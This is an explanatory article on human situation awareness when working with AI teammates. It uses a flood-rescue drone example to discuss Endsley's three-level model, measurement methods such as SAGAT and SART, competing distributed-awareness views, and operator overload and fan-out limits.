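# Situation awareness in people who work with AI teammates: perception, comprehension and projection under overload and moral disengagement

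## The three levels and what an AI teammate adds to them

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current knowledge of the elements of a changing situation, what they mean and how they are likely to change in the near future. The idea comes from military flying, where crews understood its importance as early as the First World War. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since applied it to air traffic control, power plants, driving, medicine and emergency response. In all of these fields, people must make many decisions in a short time, and each decision depends on up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation.

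The most widely used account of situation awareness (SA) is that of Mica Endsley, an American engineer. Her 1988 definition has three levels: "the perception of the elements in the environment" within a certain region and period (Level 1), "the comprehension of their meaning" (Level 2) and "the projection of their status ..." (Level 3). *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, opens its SA chapter with this definition and cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. That is a respectable number, but it doesn't show how many studies looked for a link and found none. The committee also relies on Endsley's own publications at almost every step, so its endorsement is not quite independent.

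The model is still popular outside that circle. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review from April 2026, calls it the dominant framework in fields from aviation to human-robot interaction. *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research* agrees that it is by far the most widespread. But it adds that researchers have never settled on one definition, and that some of Endsley's rivals place awareness in the whole system of people and machines rather than in one person.

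### The levels in a flooded town

ARLIS (2021), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes a small unit of people and robots that searches a disaster area for victims, assesses their condition, decides on the spot who needs immediate evacuation and reports to a command centre. A version of this unit with flying robots is a convenient hypothetical example.

A river has flooded a small town, and it is getting dark. One operator sits in a van at the edge of the water and supervises four drones with ordinary and heat-sensing cameras. An AI flies the search pattern, flags warm shapes that may be survivors, shows a confidence figure beside each flag, and proposes the order in which the only rescue boat should reach them. The operator can accept the order, change it, or send a drone back for a second look. Drone 2 has just flagged one warm shape on the roof of a garage, and Drone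 4 has flagged two at the upstairs window of a house. The AI proposes sending the boat to the house first.

At Level 1, perception, the operator notices the relevant elements and their state, without yet judging who is in danger. Here the elements are both flags, their positions, the confidence figures, the charge left in each battery and the water level at each building. Endsley also includes how the elements are changing, so the operator must notice that the water is rising, and how fast.

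Level 2, comprehension, means combining the perceived elements and understanding what they mean for the operator's goals. The garage is low, and the water is 30 centimetres below the edge of its roof. The upper floor of the house will stay dry all night. The one person on the garage is therefore worse off than the two at the window. Endsley notes that a novice may perceive every element that an expert perceives and still understand much less of what they mean together.

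Level 3, projection, means predicting what will happen next. The water rises 20 centimetres an hour, so it will reach the garage roof in an hour and a half. The boat needs an hour to get to the house and back, then another half hour to reach the garage. If the operator accepts the AI's order and sends the boat to the house first, it will reach the garage just as the water reaches the roof. An operator can read the gauge correctly and understand that the garage is the worse place to be without working out these times.

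The elements differ from job to job, and Endsley thought they were the only part of SA that nobody could specify for all fields at once. A list written for fighter pilots is of little use in the van. Analysts have to work out what the person in each role needs at each of the three levels. The National Academies committee notes that military aviation and command and control have long used systematic methods to do this.

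### Knowledge, decision and action

Endsley published the full model, which treats SA as a state of knowledge, in 1995. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that SA excludes the process of acquiring that knowledge, called situation assessment, and the decision and action that follow. Someone with perfect SA can decide badly because of poor training, or decide well and then fail to carry the decision out. It would not be a failure of SA if the operator in the van understood everything about the garage but sent the boat to the house because a standing order requires crews to go where most people are, or if the operator chose the garage and the boat's engine failed.

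The separation matters most when looking for the cause of a disaster. Endsley's example was the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. She read the reports as showing that the crew mistook a civilian aircraft for a hostile one. Their rule for dealing with a hostile aircraft (warn it, then fire if it does not respond) was not at fault, so better training in choosing an action would presumably not have helped.

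In the model, attention and working memory limit SA. People need attention to perceive, to think about what they have perceived and to choose a response. The supply is small, and once it runs out, knowing more about one element means knowing less about another. An operator who studies drone 4's picture of the window, for example, is not looking at drone 2's battery. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and combine what they are thinking about. Projection, such as the calculation about the boat, burdens it most because the operator has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the future state.

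People rely on mental models, which are lasting knowledge of how a system works, because they could hardly manage such tasks if they had to build every picture from nothing in working memory. Endsley took the account of how these models work from John Holland and colleagues, who wrote on learning in the 1980s. A mental model contains categories for what a person sees, so an operator can judge that a warm shape of a certain size on a roof is probably a human being. It also contains rules for how things in each category change over time, such as that a person in wet clothes cools and the heat signature fades. People refine both the categories and the rules by comparing what they expected with what happened. Default values fill the gap where they have no particular information. An experienced operator who recognises a pattern gets much of Level 2 and Level 3 from the mental model almost at once,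 with little load on working memory. But defaults can also mislead, because one that holds in daylight (flags over roofs are usually right) may not hold over wet metal at dusk.

Goals also support situation awareness by determining which elements are relevant, and those elements change as the goal changes. Battery charge is a detail while the operator is looking for survivors, but it becomes almost the only relevant element once the goal is to get four drones home before they fall into the water.

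Endsley also included a person's confidence in their SA as a component of it. People often act on uncertain information, and a small change in how much they trust a source can reverse their conclusion. With an AI in the van, the operator needs to distinguish the confidence figure on the screen from their own estimate of how reliable that figure is.

*A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* criticizes the 1995 model for treating teams lightly and barely covering automation and intelligent agents, an obvious gap when studying people who work with AI. It attributes the gap to when the model was written. The criticism is fair, but it is a little hard on the model's author, who had warned since the late 1980s that automation could make SA more necessary and also harder to maintain, because operators no longer handle the information themselves.

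### When the machine becomes a teammate

Researchers disagree about whether an AI can be a teammate. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a forum of human factors specialists, summarizes the positions. Some researchers say it cannot, because AI systems lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Others reply that rescue teams have long worked with dogs, which also lack human cognition. The National Academies committee avoids the dispute by defining a team by its interdependent work, without requiring every member to be human. This seems sensible for SA, because an AI that does part of the work and acts partly on its own initiative changes the operator's task whether or not it counts as a teammate.

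Research on human teams usually distinguishes taskwork from teamwork. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* describes taskwork as the work a team has to do, such as rescuing people from a burning building, and teamwork as the collaborative side of it, such as communicating, leading and managing conflict. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) applies this distinction to SA and adds awareness of the AI, so a human-AI team needs taskwork SA, agent SA and teamwork SA. In the van, these are awareness of the search, of the AI and of how work is divided between the AI and the operator. Each has its own perception, comprehension and projection, which gives the operator nine things to know, compared with three for the single operator of 1995. The entries here are illustrations from the flooded town, not Endsley's own.

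| | Level 1: perception | Level 2: comprehension | Level 3: projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taskwork SA** (the search) | Where the warm shapes are and how high the water stands | Who is in the greatest danger | Which roof the water will reach first |
| **Agent SA** (the AI) | Which drones are flying, their charge, the confidence beside each flag | Whether a flag over a wet metal roof deserves that confidence | Where the AI will send drone 2 next, and when its flags will become less reliable |
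| **Teamwork SA** (the division of work) | Which flags the AI has passed on and which still await a check | Whose job an unchecked flag is at this moment | When the AI will next need a decision, and whether the operator will be free to make it |

The top row would be much the same if the operator were flying the drones by hand, but the other two exist because of the AI. According to the National Academies committee, agent SA includes the AI's status, assignments and goals, its progress, the validity of its underlying data, its confidence, its ability to do the job and its projected actions. The committee listed these as research needs in 2022, so it did not consider the problem of conveying them solved at that time.

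The bottom row does not show that the division of work may become less stable. With older automation it was mostly fixed. The autopilot held the altitude, the pilot knew that it did, and that knowledge could stay in the pilot's mental model for years. The committee expects that in future teams responsibility for a task may pass between person and AI from one moment to the next, depending on who is better placed to do it. The operator must then keep perceiving who is doing what instead of relying on background knowledge. Suppose the AI hands drone 2's camera to the operator because smoke has made the AI's flags unreliable. If the operator misses the handover, nobody will be watching the garage, but the operator will assume that the AI still is.

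Operators also struggle to build and maintain accurate mental models of an AI teammate. Endsley points out that AI systems that learn create new difficulties for both SA and mental models. After a season of learning where the system's flags go wrong, an operator may return to find that it makes different errors. Rescue teams often form for a single emergency, which leaves little time to learn how teammates work. The committee, writing about hastily formed military teams, observes that members who have hardly worked together lack a good understanding of one another's capabilities and perspectives. A new AI teammate is presumably at least as hard to understand as a new human one.

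The committee extends situation awareness to the operator's own condition. Someone who notices that they are tired, overworked or undertrained can pass a task on before they fail at it. The committee suggests that an AI might likewise track its own performance and alert the human when it nears its limits. It explains in a footnote that "self-awareness" in this sense does not imply any form of consciousness.

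*When robots reshape teams*, a February 2026 paper on search and rescue, summarises two findings from earlier research. A reliable robot that takes over the simpler jobs can lower a person's workload and help them keep SA. Yet studies consistently report that teams of people and machines process information less efficiently than all-human teams, and have weaker SA and performance. Both findings can be true if the machine reduces each person's taskwork but adds agents and handovers to keep track of, though this explanation is an inference that the paper does not test in this form. The machines in the older studies were also much less capable than current ones.

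There is less direct evidence than the size of the field suggests. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experimental studies of human-AI teaming published between 2015 and 2025. Researchers most often examined performance, followed by trust, explainability and transparency, decision-making, and team processes. SA is not among those five, although some studies may well have measured it under another heading. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, because their methods varied too much for one scale.

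### Team SA and shared SA

Endsley describes a team's awareness with two concepts, team SA and shared SA. Team SA is the degree to which "every team member has the SA required for his or her ...". Shared SA, a term she defined with a colleague in 2001, is the degree to which members "possess the same SA on shared SA requirements", meaning the things more than one of them needs to know.

Team SA is the degree to which each member knows what their own job requires. If the boat's pilot needs to know that a power line is down across the street, it is not enough for the operator to know. Shared SA is the degree to which members agree on the information they both need. The pilot and the operator both need the position of the garage, so they should have the same position for it. The pilot has no use for drone 4's battery charge, and displaying it would only take up attention. The goal is therefore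 not for everyone to know everything, which would make the team worse under pressure.

Shared SA can be high while team SA is low. This happens when two members agree on everything both their jobs require, but one of them lacks information that only their own job requires. Members can also agree and both be wrong, as when the AI flags a warm ventilation outlet as a person and the operator accepts it.

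Members can also agree at Level 1 but disagree at Level 2. In one incident from the files of the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, a three-engine airliner lost an engine while levelling off at 41,000 feet. The crew told the controller that they had shut an engine down and needed 24,000 feet. He had other traffic at 35,000, so he cleared them to 37,000 and kept refusing their requests to go lower. Both sides knew the aircraft's position and height, and that an engine was out, so a comparison of what they perceived would have found almost no difference. But the controller had often heard that this type could fly all day on two engines, so he took the request for a routine one. The crew knew that the aircraft could not hold its height, but they never declared an emergency because they also knew it could fly safely lower down.

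Both parties there were human, with similar training and a common language. The committee warns that a person and an AI have different sensors and will probably interpret the data through quite different models, so the opportunities for mismatch are "significant". In the flooded town, the AI and the operator may have the same coordinates for the garage, but the AI ranks it as a site with one probable survivor, while the operator expects its roof to be under water in ninety minutes.

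It is less clear what to do about this. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) notes that research on team SA long covered only people, on the grounds that unintelligent machines have no SA to share, and argues that AI agents now need cognitive architectures that correspond to human psychological processes. That is a demanding requirement. The National Academies committee emphasizes displays, communication and training that bring the human's and the AI's pictures of the situation into line, none of which requires the AI to work as a mind does. For example, if the screen showed that the ranking left out the water level, the operator could take it into account.

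Both approaches and the evidence for them draw on research into human teams. Studies have found that team SA and shared SA predict team performance, but the committee presents these studies as work on human teams whose models "may be leveraged" for teams with an AI. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) also starts from team SA, but warns that agentic AI strains the concept's premises, which come from human teams and more predictable systems. The definitions apply to the van without much trouble, but it is for now mostly an inference that high shared SA between an operator and an AI leads to better rescues.

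### Overload and moral disengagement

Overload occurs when a task demands more attention or working memory than the operator has. In the van, it might happen at the thirtieth flag in ten minutes, when checking one roof means leaving the others unwatched.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards, such as shifting responsibility to others. An operator who has come to see the order of rescue as the AI's choice may have plenty of attention to spare but no longer feel responsible for looking out for the person on the garage roof.

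## Measuring each level, and the dispute over whose awareness counts

An operator who sends the boat to the garage first may have worked out when the water will reach the roof, or may have made a lucky guess. Researchers can learn little from the boat's course about what the operator knew, so they have to ask. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s for flight simulators.

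### Questions in a frozen simulation

Before anyone uses the simulator, analysts carry out a goal-directed task analysis. They interview experienced operators and build a hierarchy that runs from the operator's goals, through the decisions each goal requires, to the information each decision needs. In the van, one goal is to rescue the people in greatest danger first, and one decision it requires is where to send the boat next. Each piece of information behind that decision, such as the height of the water or the boat's arrival time, becomes a question at one of the three levels.

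Not every question will do. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, it should concern something relevant to the operator's SA, be clear, leave no room for opinion and have an answer that is easy to mark right or wrong. "Is the AI doing a good job?" fails on most counts. For the moment at which drones 2 and 4 have raised their flags, usable questions might look like this, with the right answers in brackets:

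| | About the search | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | How far is the water below the edge of the garage roof? (30 centimetres) | Which drone's flag has the lower confidence figure? (drone 2's) |
| **Level 2** | Which flagged site is in greater danger? (the garage) | Which of these did the AI leave out when it ranked the sites: the number of people, the distance or the water level? (the water level) |
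| **Level 3** | How long will it take the water to reach the garage roof? (an hour and a half) | Which building will drone 2 search next? (the school) |

The operator then runs the search in the simulator. At a random moment the simulation stops and the screens go blank so the operator cannot look anything up. The researcher asks the questions, the screens come back on and the search continues. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, collects the recommended settings. Operators should have three to five practice trials. Each trial should have at least two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart, with the first no earlier than three minutes in. Each freeze should last two minutes at most and contain about 10 to 15 questions. The timing has to be random because an operator who can predict a freeze can memorise the screen beforehand.

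Afterwards the researcher checks the answers against the simulator's record or the judgment of experts who had full knowledge of the situation, and scores the three levels separately. Scoring the answers about the AI requires a record of what it displayed, which data it used and what it planned to do. This record is easy to provide as long as the AI follows a fixed search pattern.

### What a profile of scores shows

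Suppose an operator answers 12 questions at each level over several freezes, and gets 11 right on perception (92%), 8 on comprehension (67%) and 5 on projection (42%). This operator has seen nearly everything on the screens, so brighter flags would not help much. A display that calculates arrival times might help, and so might practice at estimating them. A single total would hide the problem, because the operator's 24 out of 36 (67%) is also the total for someone who gets 8 right at every level and has a quite different weakness.

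The profile also doesn't show which questions were missed. The one missed perception question counts the same as any other, but it may have been about the water level, on which the rescue depends. If half the questions at each level concern the AI, the 8 correct comprehension answers could be 6 out of 6 about the search and 2 out of 6 about the AI.

Each score is also based on only 12 answers, so a single answer changes it by about eight percentage points. Even if the questions are independent, which is doubtful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 86% for comprehension (8 out of 12) and from about 19% to 68% for projection (5 out of 12). These ranges overlap so much that the drop between the two levels could be due to chance. If every question offered three possible answers, guessing would get four right on average, only one fewer than this operator's projection score. Researchers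 therefore need many operators or many freezes before they can trust the shape of a profile.

The profile also doesn't show why a score is low. The operator who scored 42% on projection may have had no working memory left for the calculation about the boat. Or they may have had plenty, but left projection to the AI because the order of rescue seemed to be its responsibility. SAGAT would give the same score in either case, so a study would also have to measure workload and felt responsibility to distinguish overload from moral disengagement.

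### Questions during the task, and ratings after it

Researchers can't pause a real flood to question the people responding to it. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask questions one at a time while people work with their displays still on. Operators can put off a question until they have time for it, and the researcher records how long they took and whether they were right. The method is based on the idea that an operator who knows exactly where to find the water level is nearly as well off as one who remembers it, which is reasonable for people working in a van full of screens.

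But it also makes SPAM awkward for studying overload. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so operators may answer slowly because they are busy rather than unaware. They can also delay answering, so an operator with thirty unchecked flags will presumably wait until the rush is over, and the test then misses the minutes when awareness was most likely to fail.

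Surprisingly, SPAM may also disturb people more than a freeze does. In Endsley's 2021 review, 6 of 15 studies with SPAM found that it harmed performance or affected workload, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such harm. A study from the construction industry found the opposite. One plausible explanation for Endsley's result is that a freeze stops the task, whereas a SPAM question adds a second task.

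A freeze may still change awareness even if performance stays the same. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, early critics of the field, objected in 1995 that the questions themselves can prompt people to recall things and change how relevant those things seem. Questions about an AI seem especially likely to do this. An operator asked what the AI left out of its ranking learns that it leaves things out, and may check the next ranking more carefully.

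The easiest method is to have operators rate themselves after the task. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The usual score is understanding plus supply of attention minus demand. For example, a hypothetical operator who rates understanding at 5, supply at 5 and demand at 4 scores 6. If only the demand rating changes, rising to 7, the score falls to 3 even though the operator reports the same understanding. This helps explain why *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper for people who test military equipment, repeats the complaint that SART largely measures mental workload.

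Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and tests whose questions have right answers, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that this is because self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their SA. In one study that measured accuracy and confidence separately, SART scores rose with confidence and fell as accuracy rose. People also tend to rate their awareness by how things turned out, so the operator who guessed right about the garage will probably report having understood the situation.

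Confidence is still worth measuring, because operators who are wrong about the situation but sure they are right have no reason to check. But confidence is not the same as knowledge, so higher SART scores with a company's new AI don't show that its operators know more.

Eye trackers don't interrupt anyone and can run continuously during real work. However, they record where people look, which indicates something about perception but very little about comprehension or projection. Even for perception the results are mixed, as four of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity might measure comprehension and projection. One review found only three studies that tested this against question-based scores, and all three reported positive correlations.

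### How well the tests work

Endsley's 2021 review is the main evidence for SAGAT. It measured sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected a difference in SA that theory had predicted, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. As *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises the results, SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64%. Many researchers had not used SAGAT as intended. They asked questions only at the end of a trial, froze the task only once or twice, or merged all the answers into one score. Among the 64 studies that did use it as intended, the figure was 94%. This implies about 80% for the other 88, so the shortcuts made SAGAT less sensitive.

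The review also found that SAGAT scores predicted performance. It found no support for a link between the scores and working memory, which counters the suspicion that a test given with the screens blank only measures memory.

These are good numbers, but Endsley was reviewing her own test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* acknowledges that all of its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by her, but notes that they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The sensitivity figure would have another weakness even if more people had written the reviews, because it counts a detected difference as a success. It therefore depends on the predictions having been right and on researchers having published the studies in which they found no difference.

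There is less evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of whether the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* examined 15 instruments and recommended none as the most suitable, for lack of high-quality evidence. It could not combine its five studies of SAGAT because each had used different questions. Since the questions are tailored to the job, a score of 67% in the van is not comparable to a score of 67% in an operating theatre.

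To test whether SA predicts performance, Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between the two from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that about 7% of the variation in performance goes along with variation in SA. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness might go with slightly worse performance. The researchers conclude that improving SA may not improve performance much, and that the major theories may need revision. They had earlier criticised Endsley's 2021 review for methods that filter results by statistical significance, which can make the link look stronger than it is.

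*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a "moderately" positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The two accounts are probably closer than they sound, since a correlation of 0.3 already counts as medium by a common rule of thumb.

For someone deciding whether a better display is worth buying, the average correlation of 0.26 is a better guide than a count of studies that found a link, and the wide range of results is a reason to measure performance as well as SA. Defenders of the three levels can fairly reply that the model doesn't predict a strong correlation, since decisions, skill, equipment and luck also affect performance, and that including weak measures such as SART lowers the average. But the same reply would excuse almost any result, and it doesn't help the buyer decide.

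### Objections to the levels themselves

Some critics think better tests would not help because the model behind them is wrong. One complaint is that the levels look like a fixed sequence of perceiving, comprehending and then projecting. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, point out that people do much routine work in reverse. Experienced drivers steer largely by what they expect and take in very little. Sometimes they drive without attention, and what they already believe then overrides what is in front of them.

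The main rival account of individual awareness, the perceptual cycle, starts from this observation. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock proposed it in 1995, drawing on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's theory of perception. A person's mental model directs where they look, what they find changes the model, and the changed model directs the next look. An operator who believes somebody is on the garage roof points a camera at it, sees a ventilation outlet, drops the belief and turns to the next roof. On this view, awareness lies in the whole loop between person and world. It also changes the world, since every order to a drone alters the situation the operator must then be aware of.

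In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley attributes her critics' objections to misreadings of her model. She maintains that the levels are not steps that people take in order, and that the model contains a feedback loop in which people gather information and act on their surroundings. In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) also read the model as one in which higher levels direct lower ones, as when an operator who expects the garage to flood goes back to look at its gauge. They credit Jonas Lundberg with showing that the two accounts are compatible if one draws Endsley's model as a circle, with SA in the place of the mental model.

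Endsley seems to describe her own model correctly on the question of sequence, but her critics still have a point about SAGAT. Freezing the simulation shows what an operator knows at that moment, but not where they would have looked next.

Critics also complain that the model under-specifies the processes that produce awareness. Sarter and Woods called SA "just a label" for a variety of mental activities. Gao and colleagues similarly criticize Endsley's account of teams, which breaks down what a team knows but has little on how the team gains that knowledge and keeps it current. Endsley can reply that she separated the state of knowledge from the process on purpose, and that her model does name processes such as attention and working memory. But the model doesn't specify how much each process contributes, so predicting how many flags an operator can handle before projection fails still requires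 an experiment. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with Endsley about the misreadings and strongly endorsed the concept for practical use, but singled out Level 3 as both important and challenging.

The most damaging objection to SAGAT concerns the ground truth used to score the answers. Stanton and colleagues argue that the better people understand a situation, the less their picture of it resembles a full copy. Experts condense information, so an experienced operator may have combined the water's height and rate of rise into a single thought, "the garage has until nine", and forgotten both numbers. On SAGAT, this operator would get both Level 1 questions wrong and the Level 3 question right, while a novice who had memorised the gauges would get the opposite result. A careful task analysis can reduce the problem by limiting the questions to what the decision requires at that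 moment, but it can't remove the problem, because two good operators may need different information.

### Awareness in the whole system

Researchers disagree most deeply about where awareness is located. Stanton and colleagues use the loss of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as an example. Ice blocked the three tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed, so the automatic systems no longer had a valid speed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, how to stabilise the aircraft, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast.

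An analyst could use Endsley's levels to sort the crew's failures, and much of the result would be useful. But an analysis limited to the pilots' awareness would miss the start of the trouble, which began in the pitot tubes before any pilot had lost track of anything.

In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues proposed distributed SA for such cases. They define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and this knowledge may be in people or in devices. Members of the system need compatible pictures of the situation, not identical ones, and they need to pass on the parts that others can use, a process called transactive SA. In the flooded town, the water gauge, the AI, the operator and the boat's pilot each have part of the information. If the AI never receives the gauge reading, the system's awareness is incomplete, even if the operator could answer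 every question about the water correctly.

This is closer to Endsley's view of teams than the argument might suggest, since she also thinks that team members should know only what their own jobs require. The two sides differ on whether a gauge or an autopilot can have any SA. Endsley thinks that devices hold information but only people have awareness. Her charge of misunderstanding is less convincing here than it was on the sequence of levels, because the two sides understand each other well enough but want to study different things.

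The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has warned that investigators who treat SA as an individual ability can end up accusing operators of having "lost" it, which is easy to do once the outcome is known. Investigators who treat SA as distributed across the system look instead at the blocked tube or the missing gauge reading. But operators who learn that awareness belongs to the system may feel less responsible for maintaining it, and none of the measures in this field would detect that.

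Distributed SA is also hard to measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring a whole system's awareness, and the methods researchers did describe mostly modelled that awareness instead of measuring it. One technique maps pieces of knowledge and the links between them as a network, which shows where information is but gives no simple score. Stanton and colleagues themselves recommend choosing a model according to whether the problem concerns an individual, a team or a system. SAGAT is still the better instrument for finding out whether this operator, tonight, knows that the garage is about to flood.

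### Giving the AI its own three levels

An AI that chooses where to fly and whom to rescue first is a stronger candidate for awareness than a water gauge. Gao and colleagues criticize most models, and the National Academies report, for treating the machine only as one more thing for the human to be aware of. Their ATSA framework gives the human and the AI each a perceptual cycle of the same form, and adds one for the team.

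In the van, the AI's cycle runs from the drones' cameras to its estimate of where people are, then to the next leg of the search. The operator's cycle runs alongside it. When the operator tells the AI that the garage roof is low, the operator's knowledge becomes part of what the framework calls teaming understanding. The team then redivides the work, with drone 2 staying at the garage to watch the water while the operator calls the boat. The framework calls this joint action teaming control. It lets the team sample the world again or change it, and the cycle starts over.

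ATSA is useful for finding gaps. If the operator has no way to tell the AI about the roof, the link from the human's cycle to the team's is missing, and testing the operator alone would not reveal this. But Gao and colleagues derive the framework from earlier theories, not from an experiment, and its identical cycles may make the human and the AI seem more alike than they are. They acknowledge that an AI differs from people in its adaptability, programmed nature and lack of social interaction, and that strategies from human teams cannot simply be copied.

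*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* applies Endsley's levels to agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. Perception covers the inputs the system detects, including what the human has told it, and how much weight it gives them. Comprehension covers how it breaks the task into parts and what it infers about the human's aims. Projection covers the future states it anticipates, how it expects the human to react, and how it weighs competing goals.

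The paper proposes ways to measure each level but reports no results from them. For perception, researchers could use maps of which inputs influenced an output, or structured summaries of what the system took into account. For comprehension, they could test whether the system's internal states correspond to concepts that people use, such as "roof under threat", or change one fact and see whether the output changes with it. For projection, they could record how far ahead the system plans, how many alternatives it considers and how often it revises them. A summary that the AI writes about itself is probably the weakest of these measures because, as the paper warns, fluent output can mask a deep underlying divergence.

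Once researchers have measured both sides, the most important comparison, according to *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, is projection congruence, the degree to which human and AI expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. The paper recommends comparing whole ranges of expectation rather than single predictions. In an invented example, the operator sees a 60% chance that the garage roof will be under water within two hours, while the AI forecasts 95%. Both would answer "yes" to a SAGAT question about whether it will flood, so they would seem to agree completely. But their forecasts overlap by only 65% (the 60% that both give to a flood, plus the 5% that both give to a dry roof), and an operator who sees a 40% chance of a dry roof may well send the boat somewhere else first.

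Agentic AI also makes answers to the questions in the right-hand column of the table harder to score. SAGAT can score an answer about drone 2's next building because the simulator already holds the plan. An agentic system may choose its route only as it flies, and change it when a new flag appears. The question "Which building will drone 2 search next?" may then have no right answer when the simulation freezes, and the researcher would have to ask the operator for several possible routes and how likely each one is.

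## Overload, and why handing work to an AI can lower awareness

An AI teammate takes over part of the operator's work, but it also creates new work. The crew in the van don't have to fly the drones or watch four heat cameras at once, but they do have to check the flags, compare the AI's ranking with the water gauges and notice when a drone needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this exchange in 1983. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that Bainbridge's analysis also applies to AI, because manual work often falls but mental work often rises at critical times. For example, the drones may need nothing from the operator for half an hour, and then smoke drifts across the town and all four need help at once.

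### Where the extra work comes from

The simplest cause of overload is volume. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check each flag the AI raises, thirty flags in ten minutes take up 75% of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If a faster AI raises sixty flags every ten minutes, the operator can check only forty, so the backlog grows by twenty every ten minutes. Once the operator has reached this limit, a faster AI only lengthens the queue, unless the operator checks less carefully.

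Additional agents add work of a different kind. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* divided the time a person spends on each robot into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two hardly exist with a single drone, but each added drone gives the person more to look over and more half-finished problems to remember. The paper found that giving the command was a minor part of the total, so making commands faster to enter would not help much.

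Alerts make this worse by pulling the operator to a second drone before they have finished with the first. Work unrelated to the drones also takes attention away from them. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which operators neglected to monitor their agents during such busy periods. In another simulation it cites, one person controlled four vehicles, and workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, particularly when the person had to communicate. In the van, a long radio call from the command centre might be enough to overload the operator.

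### Workload and awareness are different things

Workload is how much of a person's attention and working memory a task takes up. The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate such things as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Nothing in it tests whether they know how high the water is. All four combinations of high and low are possible:

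| | High SA | Low SA |
|---|---|---|
| **High workload** | The operator checks flags without a pause but still knows that the garage will flood first | Flags arrive faster than the operator can check them, and the operator has not looked at the garage's gauge for ten minutes |
| **Low workload** | Few flags arrive, and the operator uses the time to read the gauges and work out arrival times | The AI handles nearly everything, and the operator has stopped following the search |

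Cummings and Mitchell note that SA can fall when workload is high, because too many things compete for attention, and when it is low, because of boredom and complacency (checking a machine too rarely because it is usually right). An operator with sixty flags needs less to do, but that would not help one who has stopped following the search and needs a reason to start again. Low workload scores don't show whether an operator is still aware of the situation, so someone who looked only at those scores would count both cells in the bottom row as successes.

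People can also have poor SA when no AI is involved. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people classify simulated ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Workload averaged only 258 on a scale from 0 to 500, yet in the three main scenarios participants correctly answered just 59% to 67% of true-or-false questions about the situation, when guessing would have got half of them right. They were also somewhat overconfident in their answers. The study provides a baseline for later trials with an AI adviser. Such baselines are useful because poor SA in someone who works with an AI does not show that the AI caused it.

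### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for the largest number of robots that one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back up to standard. Then:

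**number of agents = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 stands for the first robot.

Suppose each drone can search for 8 minutes before it needs the operator, who then spends 2 minutes on it. The formula gives 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator spends 2 minutes on the first drone, then 2 on each of the other four, and gets back to the first just as its 8 minutes run out.

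On this schedule, each drone takes up 2 minutes in every 10, so five drones keep the operator busy 100% of the time, far above the 70% at which performance seems to suffer. Three drones would take up 60% and four would take up 80%. The formula gives the maximum number of drones, and an operator handling that many is already close to overload.

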